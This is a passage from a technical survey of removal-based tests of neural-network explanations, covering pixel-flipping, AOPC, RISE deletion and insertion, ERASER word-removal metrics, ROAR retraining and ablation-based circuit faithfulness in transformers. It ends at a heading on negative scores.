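# Testing explanations by removal, from pixel deletion curves to circuit ablation

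## What it means to test an explanation by removing things

A removal test checks an explanation of a neural network that marks certain parts as important, such as pixels in an image, words in a sentence or pieces of the network itself. Researchers delete those parts, or everything else, then run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Such tests became common for image classifiers from about 2015. By 2026 they were also the main way to judge claims about which pieces of a language model carry out a particular task.

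### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers first used these tests on feature attributions, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. A feature attribution might be a heat map over a photograph, or a signed number for each entry in a patient's record. Many methods produce such scores, and they often disagree. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four of them on a single diabetes prediction by a neural network. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, scored the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients, another standard method, scored it as evidence for diabetes. Unless the two scores measure different things, at least one is wrong.

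Asking people which explanation looks better doesn't show which one accurately describes how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this program because the nicer-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Confusing the two properties could do harm in court, where a judge might take a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning.

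An explanation of a real network also can't be checked against a known correct answer. Annotators can outline the dog in a photograph, but the classifier may have relied on the snow behind it, in which case a faithful explanation would highlight the snow. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right label in the world from those that influence the model's prediction, including spurious ones. Faithfulness concerns the second set, and nobody has a list of those features for a real network. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to write the list would not need the explanation.

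Artificial data partly avoid this problem. In FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with separable parts, researchers can remove a wing or a beak without leaving a hole in the picture and record how the prediction changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the design to black-and-white images, tables and time series. But the "true" importance of a wing is still defined as the change in output when the wing is removed.

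For ordinary models and data, researchers fall back on proxy metrics. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations.

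### Why removal looks like a way out

The reasoning behind removal is simple. If a part matters to the output, taking it away should change the output, and if it doesn't matter, taking it away should change nothing. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and $x \setminus S$ for the same input without the parts in the set $S$. The importance of $S$ is then

$$f(x) - f(x \setminus S).$$

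*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this idea to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", one of his five methods for inferring causes. Psychologists call the same reasoning a subtractive counterfactual, as when people ask whether a crash would have happened if the driver had taken another road. Removal appeals to anyone worried that an explanation may only seem plausible, because the measurement comes from the model rather than from human opinion.

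A researcher can run the test in two ways. One is to delete the parts with the highest scores and expect a large change, which measures what natural language researchers call comprehensiveness. The other is to keep only those parts and expect little change, which measures sufficiency. The two measures can give different results. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "delightful", and either word is enough for a classifier to call the review positive. Deleting "superb" barely changes the score, even though the classifier would still call the review positive if "superb" were the only word left. Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumption that parts contribute independently among those behind tests of heat maps, but decline to endorse it.

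### Something has to fill the gap

The term $x \setminus S$ in the formula is hard to put into practice. An image classifier built for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels computes its output from 150,528 numbers and has no way to represent a missing pixel. In text, one can delete a word and close up the sentence, but the shortened sentence is a new input, often an ungrammatical one. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that earlier tests on text either deleted words in this way or replaced them with a fixed value.

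Covert and colleagues state this formally. The model is a function $f$ of a complete input, but a removal test needs a different function, $F(x, S)$, where $S$ now stands for the features that remain. $F$ must ignore the values of all the other features, and it should agree with $f$ when nothing is missing. Many functions satisfy these conditions, and $f$ does not determine which one to use, so whoever runs the test partly decides what the model "would do" without a feature. They usually do this by choosing a replacement value for the missing part.

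Setting the missing features to zero is the easiest option, but it can overlook features that matter. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the background pixels are already zero. The empty space at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but writing zeros over that space changes nothing, so the test scores it as irrelevant. Blurring can leave a large, smooth object such as a mountain recognizable, and Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove features.

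Other methods average the model's output over many possible replacement values. Take a model that predicts illness from height and weight, and suppose a researcher wants to remove the weight of a very tall man. Drawing weights at random from the whole dataset corresponds to

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $x_S$ stands for the features that remain and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the rest. Some draws will pair the man's height with the weight of a child. Drawing only weights that are likely for someone of that height gives $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ instead. This avoids the impossible people, but it is hard to compute. It also has a side effect that Covert and colleagues acknowledge: a feature can come out as important when the model never uses it, merely because it carries information about a feature that the model does use.

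"Explaining by Removing" describes 26 existing explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it studies, and how it summarises the results. Occlusion, an early method for images, replaces parts of an image with zeros, measures the model's prediction for that image, and reports the effect of each removal separately. SHAP averages over replacement values, also studies individual predictions, and reports a Shapley value, which is a weighted average of a feature's effect when added to each subset of the other features. A permutation test shuffles one feature across the dataset and measures the model's average error. The three choices are independent, so researchers can combine them freely. The paper tests 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

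These methods all produce explanations. A removal metric scores an existing explanation, but it also removes things and so must also choose a replacement. This creates a risk of circularity, which Covert and colleagues measured on 100 handwritten digits. They compared two explanations based on Shapley values. One replaced missing pixels with zeros, and the other used a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the first when pixels are missing. They then deleted pixels in order of claimed importance and plotted the rise in the model's error, with a larger area under the curve counting as better. When the metric used zeros, the zero-based explanation scored 10.3 and the surrogate-based one 4.4. When it used the surrogate, the surrogate-based explanation scored 3.2 and the zero-based one 0.5. The explanations were the same in both tests, so the higher score went to whichever one handled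 missing pixels the same way as the metric.

To run a removal test, a researcher chooses what to remove, what to replace it with, in what order or grouping to remove it, and how to score the change. When testing attributions, the researcher usually ranks the parts by relevance, removes them starting with either the most or the least relevant, and plots the model's score against the share removed to get a deletion curve.

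### Transformers and circuits

This procedure can apply to more than inputs. Covert and colleagues note that it could also explain a hidden layer of a network or any node in a computation graph. Circuit researchers remove parts of the network itself, in practice mostly parts of transformers, the design behind modern language models.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens to these lists as a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds its result back in. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) writes one step as

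$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_h a_h^{(\ell)} + \sum_m m^{(\ell)},$$

where $r^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, each $a_h$ is the output of an attention head and each $m$ is the output of an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers transform the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

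Because the contributions add up, whatever one component adds to the stream can affect any later component. Researchers draw this as a graph in which the nodes are components and each edge is a path from one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often used for this work, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and, by the count in *MechRL* (2026), roughly 32,000 edges. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, and some divide the MLP layers into individual neurons.

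A circuit is a subgraph of a model that supposedly carries out one task, such as adding two numbers. To test this, researchers run the model on examples of the task and ablate everything outside the circuit. Ablating a component means overwriting its activation, the numbers it outputs on a given input, with zeros, an average, or its activation on some other input. If the model still behaves as before, the circuit scores well on what the field calls faithfulness. Faithfulness here means how closely the output after a particular ablation matches the original, which is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of fidelity to the model's reasoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a circuit as sufficient "under specified interventions" to reproduce a behaviour, and states that the phrase is an essential part of the definition.

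Researchers also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit itself to see whether the model fails at the task. Failure is weak evidence that the circuit is specific to that task, because its components can matter to nearly every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task.

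Set side by side, the two kinds of test look like this:

| Choice | Testing a feature attribution | Testing a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What to remove | Pixels, image patches, words | Attention heads, MLP layers, neurons, edges |
| What to put in its place | Zero, grey, blur, a mean, an infilled guess | Zero, a mean activation, an activation from another input |
| Order or set | Usually step by step down a ranking | Usually everything outside the circuit at once |
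| How to score the change | Fall in the predicted probability, or area under a curve | Closeness to the full model's output, or accuracy on the task |

### Off-distribution inputs and activations

An input is off-distribution if it is unlike anything the model met in training, such as a photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey. Training on ordinary photographs did little to determine how the model behaves on this one. If the model stops recognising a dog in the photograph, the grey may have covered the evidence for the dog, or the picture may be too strange for the model to handle. The score falls by the same amount in both cases, so the fall can't show which one happened. Rawal and colleagues hold that the score of an explanation for real data should not depend at all on how the model behaves away from real data. The perturbation-based metrics they examined fail by that standard.

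Activations need a slightly different definition, since nobody trains a component on a set of example activations. An activation is off-distribution if it is unlike anything the component produces when the model runs on ordinary inputs. Zero is often not a neutral value. If a head's output always stays near some large value, for example, the rest of the network has never received a zero from it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes zeros as typically out-of-distribution, except in networks trained with randomly dropped layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component may also push later components off-distribution through the shared residual stream, and some of those may be relevant to the task. The irrelevant component would then look important, for much the same reason that a grey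 patch over empty sky might make the sky look important.

Choosing familiar replacement values helps, but the resulting combination may still be unfamiliar. A child's weight and a tall man's height are each ordinary, but no patient has both. The same could happen inside a transformer when activations from different inputs are added together.

So people who ablate components face a version of the problem that people who delete pixels faced earlier. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that feature attribution and component attribution use the same basic techniques, including perturbation, but that separate communities have developed them largely in isolation and under different names. Circuit researchers plainly know that zero can be an unusual replacement value. It is less clear whether they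 have also learned that a drop in performance is ambiguous, that the choice of replacement value can determine which explanation scores best, and that there are ways to check for both problems.

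## Deletion curves for images and text, 2015 to 2020

The deletion curve began with handwritten digits, where changing a pixel is easy to define. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for producing heatmaps, and wanted to test the heatmaps by more than their appearance. LRP works backwards from the network's output score. At each layer, it divides the score among the neurons that contributed to it, until every pixel has a positive or negative share.

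They tested the LRP scores by pixel flipping. Nearly every pixel in these images is close to pure black or pure white, which they coded as 1 and −1, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. In about a thousand images of threes and a thousand of fours, they flipped the pixels with the highest scores first and tracked the network's average prediction for the correct digit. The average fell sharply, but it fell only slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero.

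The pixel-flipping test partly measured the effect of reversing evidence, which is a bigger change than removing it. For example, the blank space on the left of a 3 is evidence that the digit isn't an 8, and LRP gave that space high scores. Turning it black drew in the missing strokes, and the network began to classify the threes as eights. Bach and colleagues had also, unusually, trained the network on images with random black and white specks added to 10% of the pixels, so scattered flipped pixels weren't entirely new to it.

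They doubted that the procedure would transfer easily to photographs, where a pixel has no natural opposite. They wrote that a grey box might hide a flower, but not a grey road or a koala's fur. They offered pixel flipping as a starting point.

### Replacing regions of a photograph with noise

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to colour photographs and gave it the form that most later work follows. They reduce a heatmap to an ordered set of locations in the image,

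$$\mathcal{O} = (r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L),$$

where $r_1$ has the highest relevance score and $r_L$ the lowest. They then damage the image one location at a time, most relevant first:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L.$$

The function $g$ destroys the information around $r_k$. Each step starts from the image that the previous step left behind, so the damage accumulates. The score for the heatmap is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

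$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(0)}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}\right) \right\rangle.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. A larger AOPC is better. Early drops count for more than late ones, because a drop at step 1 also lowers $f(x^{(k)})$ at every later step unless the score recovers.

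In the experiments, $g$ replaced a square of 9 by 9 pixels with uniform noise, in which every colour value was equally likely. Samek and colleagues stopped after replacing 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the ranking of the highly relevant regions. They used 5,040 images each from MIT Places and SUN397, which consist of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, and from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that mostly show objects. They repeated the process 10 times to average out the noise, and compared every heatmap with a random ordering of the squares.

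They chose noise because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in "arbitrary ways" lowered the score. A fill designed for a particular purpose might lower the score for reasons unrelated to the region's relevance. The aim is sensible, but uniform noise is still one particular kind of fill. Ten draws all produce patches of coloured static with hard edges, unlike anything in an ordinary photograph.

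LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. Its closest competitor was deconvolution, which also sends a signal backwards through the network but discards negative evidence. Sensitivity maps, which show how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in each pixel, did worse. Samek and colleagues were evaluating a method that one of them, Bach, had helped invent. They responded to this concern by saying that the test does not use LRP's rule for dividing up the score, which seems correct but only a partial answer.

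All the methods beat the random ordering by much more on ImageNet than on the scene datasets, which Samek and colleagues explained by noting that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. In a smaller experiment, they found that AOPC rose with a network's accuracy during training, and they saw this as a possible way to judge networks without labelled data. The result also means that a high AOPC can't be credited to the heatmap alone.

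Oddly, the sensitivity maps did worse than the random ordering on SUN397, although they did better than random on MIT Places, at least for the first steps. Both tests used the same classifier, which had been trained on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues concluded that the SUN397 photographs lay "outside the data manifold", in a region where training had not properly shaped the classifier, so its responses to small changes there were a poor guide. They applied this reasoning to intact photographs from another dataset, but not to their own test images, which contained up to 100 squares of static. The concern that such altered images also lie outside the data manifold later became the main objection to the whole approach.

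### Deletion and insertion

Most image papers now report two metrics, deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE* to compare their heatmap method with others. The method, also called RISE, dims random parts of an image thousands of times, records the classifier's output each time, and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

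Deletion works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the next $N$ pixels to zero, in order of claimed importance.
3. Run the classifier again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probabilities against the share of pixels removed and take the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

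Insertion runs the other way:

1. Make a heavily blurred copy of the image and record the probability for it.
2. Copy the next $N$ pixels from the original into the blurred version, again starting with the most important.
3. Run the classifier and record the new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the original image is back.
5. Take the area under the curve. A larger area is better.

The two metrics fill in missing pixels differently because Petsiuk and colleagues saw a problem with each fill. If the first pixels added to a blank canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may report a balloon with high confidence because it is responding to the outline of the patch. A blurred canvas avoids most of the sharp edges. It also gave every method a higher score, which Petsiuk and colleagues mention as a reason for adopting it.

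Blur often removes too little information for deletion, because a good classifier can work out what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore used a constant value. They described the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, which is not quite the same as removing its evidence. The removed region also has an outline, and *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), on explaining classifiers of extremely large images, warns that deletion can reward the region's shape instead of its content.

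RISE scored best on both metrics. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, its deletion area was 0.108. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, had 0.122, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and activations from inside the network, had 0.123. The insertion areas were 0.727 for RISE, 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. A fourth method, which slides a blank square across the image, came last on both metrics, and the order was the same for a second network. But RISE makes its heatmaps by dimming pixels towards zero, and the deletion metric also sets pixels to zero. In Covert and colleagues' experiment with digits, this kind of match between method and metric decided which method won. The insertion result is somewhat better evidence, since insertion starts from a blurred image.

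### A worked example

Suppose an image has only four regions and a classifier gives it a score of 0.9. A heatmap ranks the regions from 1 (most relevant) to 4. Removing them in that order, and then in the reverse order, gives these scores:

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Least relevant first | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

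For the AOPC, subtract each score from 0.9 and average the five differences. Most relevant first, this gives

$$\frac{0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8}{5} = 0.50.$$

In the reverse order, it gives

$$\frac{0 + 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.8}{5} = 0.30.$$

For the deletion area, join the points with straight lines and measure what lies beneath them. Each region is a quarter of the image, and the two end points count half:

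$$\frac{0.45 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05}{4} = 0.375.$$

The reverse order gives

$$\frac{0.45 + 0.85 + 0.7 + 0.45 + 0.05}{4} = 0.625.$$

Both measures favour the heatmap's own order, which has the higher AOPC and the lower deletion score. *Look at the Variance!* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) treats the deletion score as one minus the AOPC. That is only roughly true. Here the AOPC is 0.50, but the deletion score is 0.375, because the AOPC measures drops from the starting score of 0.9 rather than from 1, and gives the end points full weight. Still, when both orders run until nothing is left, the two measures must agree on which order is better for a given image, because the curves start and end at the same scores.

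If insertion and deletion use the same fill, the table also gives the insertion curve. Inserting region 1 into an empty image gives the same picture as deleting regions 4, 3 and 2, so insertion is the reverse of deleting the least relevant regions first. The insertion curve for this heatmap is therefore the bottom row read from right to left (0.1, 0.45, 0.7, 0.85, 0.9), and its area is 0.625. This doesn't work for RISE, which uses different fills for insertion and deletion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, cautions that both curves depend on the choice of fill.

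The size of the steps also matters. If Samek and colleagues' procedure stopped after two of the four regions, the AOPC would be 0.33 for the heatmap's order and 0.08 for the reverse. If a single step removed all four, the two orders would get the same score. This happens in practice with very large images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* describes cases where the evidence covers less than 0.01% of the picture, so the first step of an ordinary deletion curve removes all of it and can't show whether the heatmap ranked it first. The paper's remedy is to space the steps logarithmically, with very small ones at the start.

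These calculations use only the heatmap's ranking of regions, not its actual values. The curves would be identical whether regions 1 and 2 had relevances of 100 and 3 or 4 and 3. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats deletion and insertion as ranking problems and trains a network to produce heatmaps that score well on both. It defines importance by these two metrics. But it also had to design the training to limit "pixel-level shortcut artifacts", which suggests that a network can learn to improve these scores without finding better explanations. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence of good explanations when a method has been trained to achieve it.

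### Sharp and spread-out heatmaps

Deletion and insertion scores can rank methods differently, although they agreed in the RISE paper. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) compared RISE with their own method, HSIC, on four image classifiers. On all four, HSIC had the better deletion score and RISE had the better insertion score. On ResNet50, the deletion areas were 0.105 for HSIC and 0.114 for RISE, and the insertion areas were 0.481 for HSIC and 0.554 for RISE.

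They suggest that the results split because HSIC's heatmaps are sharp and RISE's are spread out. Deletion starts from an intact image, and a map does well if removing the first few pixels it ranks highest breaks the prediction. Once the probability is near zero, the ranking of the remaining pixels hardly matters. Insertion starts from almost nothing, and a few isolated pixels, however important, may not be enough for the classifier to recognise anything. A broader map also adds secondary evidence from around the main features, so the probability rises sooner.

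Novello and colleagues tested this by changing the resolution of HSIC's maps for one classifier, averaging over 27 runs with different settings. Going from a 6 by 6 grid to a 10 by 10 grid improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340, so the better grid size depended on the metric.

Novello and colleagues prefer deletion because its decisive steps involve images close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from the original. Fel and colleagues give a similar reason: the first few pixels inserted have a disproportionate effect on the score. Novello and colleagues probably made this worse by starting insertion from a black image rather than a blurred one. But deletion ends at the same black image, and the classifier may stop treating the images as normal after only a few pixels are removed, depending on how unusual the first holes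 are to it.

### Removing words

Text seems to suit removal better than photographs do, because a word is a discrete unit that can be deleted. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, extended LRP from pixels to words, and by 2019 several groups were testing word scores by deleting the highest-scoring words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the idea into a benchmark with seven datasets, including film reviews, factual claims and reports of clinical trials. In each dataset, people had marked the passages that justify the correct answer.

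Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects. DeYoung and colleagues write the two measures mentioned earlier as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If the four regions in the worked example were words and the explanation selected the top two, comprehensiveness would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency would be 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

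These definitions need a fixed set of words, but most attribution methods give every word a score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compute results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average them. They cite Samek and colleagues and use the same name for the average, AOPC. Using percentages makes the scores comparable between a 16-token sentence and an article of several thousand tokens. They also report the scores of random rankings for comparison.

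On film reviews, where the model was highly accurate, the results were:

| Source of the word scores | Match with human highlights (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights, which show how heavily the network weighted each word when combining them, matched human highlights most closely. LIME matched them barely better than chance but did best on both removal scores. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. A benchmark that used only human highlights would have ranked attention first, which is wrong if the removal scores are right. The two removal scores also ranked attention and gradients in opposite orders.

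The scores were hard to interpret when the model was poor. On the clinical trial reports, comprehensiveness for a weaker model was −0.002 with attention and −0.001 with a random ranking. With gradients, sufficiency was −0.138, so the model was more confident when given a few extracted fragments than when given the full article. This could equally mean that the explanation was excellent or that the model behaves erratically on fragments.

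LIME's success also deserves some caution, because LIME and the metric both rely on how the model responds to altered inputs. Fel and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared several methods on BERT, a widely used language model, by deleting up to 20 words from each of 1,000 film review sentences. Occlusion, applied to one word at a time, did best, scoring 0.531 (lower is better) against 0.598 for the better of their own two methods. On ImageNet photographs, occlusion had done worse than every other method and even worse than deleting pixels at random. Fel and colleagues traced the result on text to the way their own method removed about half the words at once. When they lowered the proportion to about 5%, making its removals more like the metric's, its score improved to 0.527.

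Scores from different models are harder still to compare. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why with two small linear models that each take four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4,$$

$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

In a linear model, the correct attributions are the weights times the inputs, so we can test a perfect explanation of each model. The perfect explanation scores 0.75 on comprehensiveness for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$. The scores differ only because $f_2$ relies mostly on one input. Interactions between inputs also matter, since redundant inputs, like "superb" and "delightful" in the earlier film review, lower even the best attainable comprehensiveness.

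Real language models differ at least as much. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the best attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. They propose searching over possible removal orders to find the highest and lowest attainable scores for each model and input, then rescaling the raw score relative to those limits. They also list eleven studies at leading venues that compared raw scores across models. Samek and colleagues' main comparison avoids this problem because it ranked heatmaps for the same classifier on the same images.

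Researchers still use both measures in modified form. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* replaces words with a mask token instead of deleting them and measures the change in log-probability, so a fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.4 counts the same as one from 0.02 to 0.01. Even for text, the replacement value depends on which tokens the model has. Edin and colleagues also use mask tokens, but GPT-2 has none, so for that model they had to use the end-of-text token.

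In a footnote, DeYoung and colleagues mention ROAR, a benchmark for image explanations, as an alternative to their scores. ROAR is similar but trains a new model for each fraction of the input removed, while they keep using the original model.

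## Remove and retrain: the objection that damaged images are unfamiliar

The deletion tests described so far run damaged inputs through the original model, so the score may fall because information was lost or just because the image is unfamiliar. In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues argued that nobody can tell these two causes apart without retraining. They proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which trains a new model on the damaged images before measuring anything. Most of the figures below come from the longer version they published in 2019.

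Others had already warned that a fill can act as new evidence, like the oval that looks like a balloon. Hooker and colleagues generalised the warning to constant fills, such as grey. A model can learn to disregard grey pixels only if its training images contain some, so a more neutral colour would not solve the problem, even if the fill $c$ carries no information about the label, which they write as $c \perp Y$.

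### The procedure

ROAR works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original images. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50.
2. Use the explanation method to score every pixel of every image, in both the training set and the test set, and rank the pixels.
3. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the channel mean, meaning the average red, green and blue values of a sample of images. Do the same for the top 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and save each result as a separate dataset.
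4. Train a new ResNet-50 from random starting weights on each dataset. Repeat this five times.
5. Measure the accuracy of the new models on test images with the same kind of damage, and average the five results. A lower accuracy is better for the explanation method.

Two rankings that don't use the model serve as controls. One is random, and the other comes from a Sobel filter, a simple formula that marks edges. An explanation method uses the trained model, so it should beat both.

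Hooker and colleagues ran the benchmark on ImageNet, bird photographs from Birdsnap and meal photographs from Food-101. They produced 540 modified datasets and trained five models on each, about 2,700 in total. Samek and colleagues had needed only a few thousand images and no training.

The random ranking gave the most direct evidence for the objection. The classifier was 76.68% accurate on clean ImageNet images. When 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, the original model's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained model still reached 63.53%. In the 2018 version, a retrained model reached 45.40% even with 99% of the pixels deleted. The original model's drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much information the deletion destroyed.

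We can't attribute the whole 63-point gap to unfamiliarity, though. Retraining removes the distribution shift, but it also produces a new model, which can learn to use the surviving pixels in ways the original never did.

### Sixteen artificial features

To show that the missing retraining could mislead, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset for which they knew the right answer. Each example has 16 features:

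$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & z > 0 \\ 0 & z \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The label $y$ depends only on $z$, a random number drawn separately for each example. Only the first four entries of the vector $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four of the 16 features contain $z$. The random number $\eta$ adds noise to all 16 features, and $\epsilon$ adds a little more.

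They then removed features in the correct order, a random order, and the worst order, which takes out the twelve useless features first. With the original model, the worst order lowered accuracy quickly, so it looked like a good explanation. When they retrained the model, accuracy held up until they had removed all twelve useless features and started removing the informative ones.

In the formula, the shared noise $\eta$ is about ten times as large as the signal, so a linear model has to cancel it by comparing features with each other. The twelve uninformative features help because they show how large $\eta$ is. Removing them disrupts the cancellation, and the original model fails. A retrained model can cancel the noise using just the four informative features.

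But this means that the original model relies on the "useless" features, so an explanation of how that particular model works should assign them some importance. ROAR treats them as irrelevant because they carry no information about the label on their own and a new model doesn't need them. The example proves that retraining can reverse the result of a removal test, but whether the new result is right depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe.

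### Most methods did no better than chance

Hooker and colleagues tested three basic methods on photographs: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. They also tested ways of combining many heatmaps. SmoothGrad makes 15 noisy copies of the image and averages their heatmaps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores instead of the average.

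The table shows the retrained models' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The last column comes from the reverse test, "keep and retrain", which deletes all but the top-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy is better there.

| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
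| Gradients | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on gradients) | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 | 53.38 |

The basic methods did no better than random deletion, and sometimes worse. The one exception was guided backpropagation, which did slightly better with 10% of pixels removed, but random deletion had its largest advantage at 90%. Ordinary SmoothGrad averages 15 heatmaps, yet it mostly did no better than a single heatmap. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than every control on all three datasets. Without retraining, all three basic methods had appeared to work, because accuracy fell steeply as the top-ranked pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues compared this to the worst ranking in the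 16-feature test, which had also looked good until they retrained the model.

They could not fully explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad performed best. Squaring a single heatmap made it only slightly better than random, so the gain came mostly from combining squaring with averaging. They noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

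In the last column, where only the top 10% of pixels remain, integrated gradients beats the random ranking by almost seven points, and VarGrad scores ten points below random. Hooker and colleagues set this version of the test aside because most methods scored within a narrow range. Across the two tests, however, the tenth of the pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest supports an accuracy of 70.38%, the tenth it ranks lowest supports 68.20%, and a random tenth supports only about 63.5%. Retrained models evidently get useful information from both ends of the ranking. One possible explanation is that the pattern of deleted pixels can itself reveal the class, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) points out. Another is the sign of the scores.

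### Negative scores

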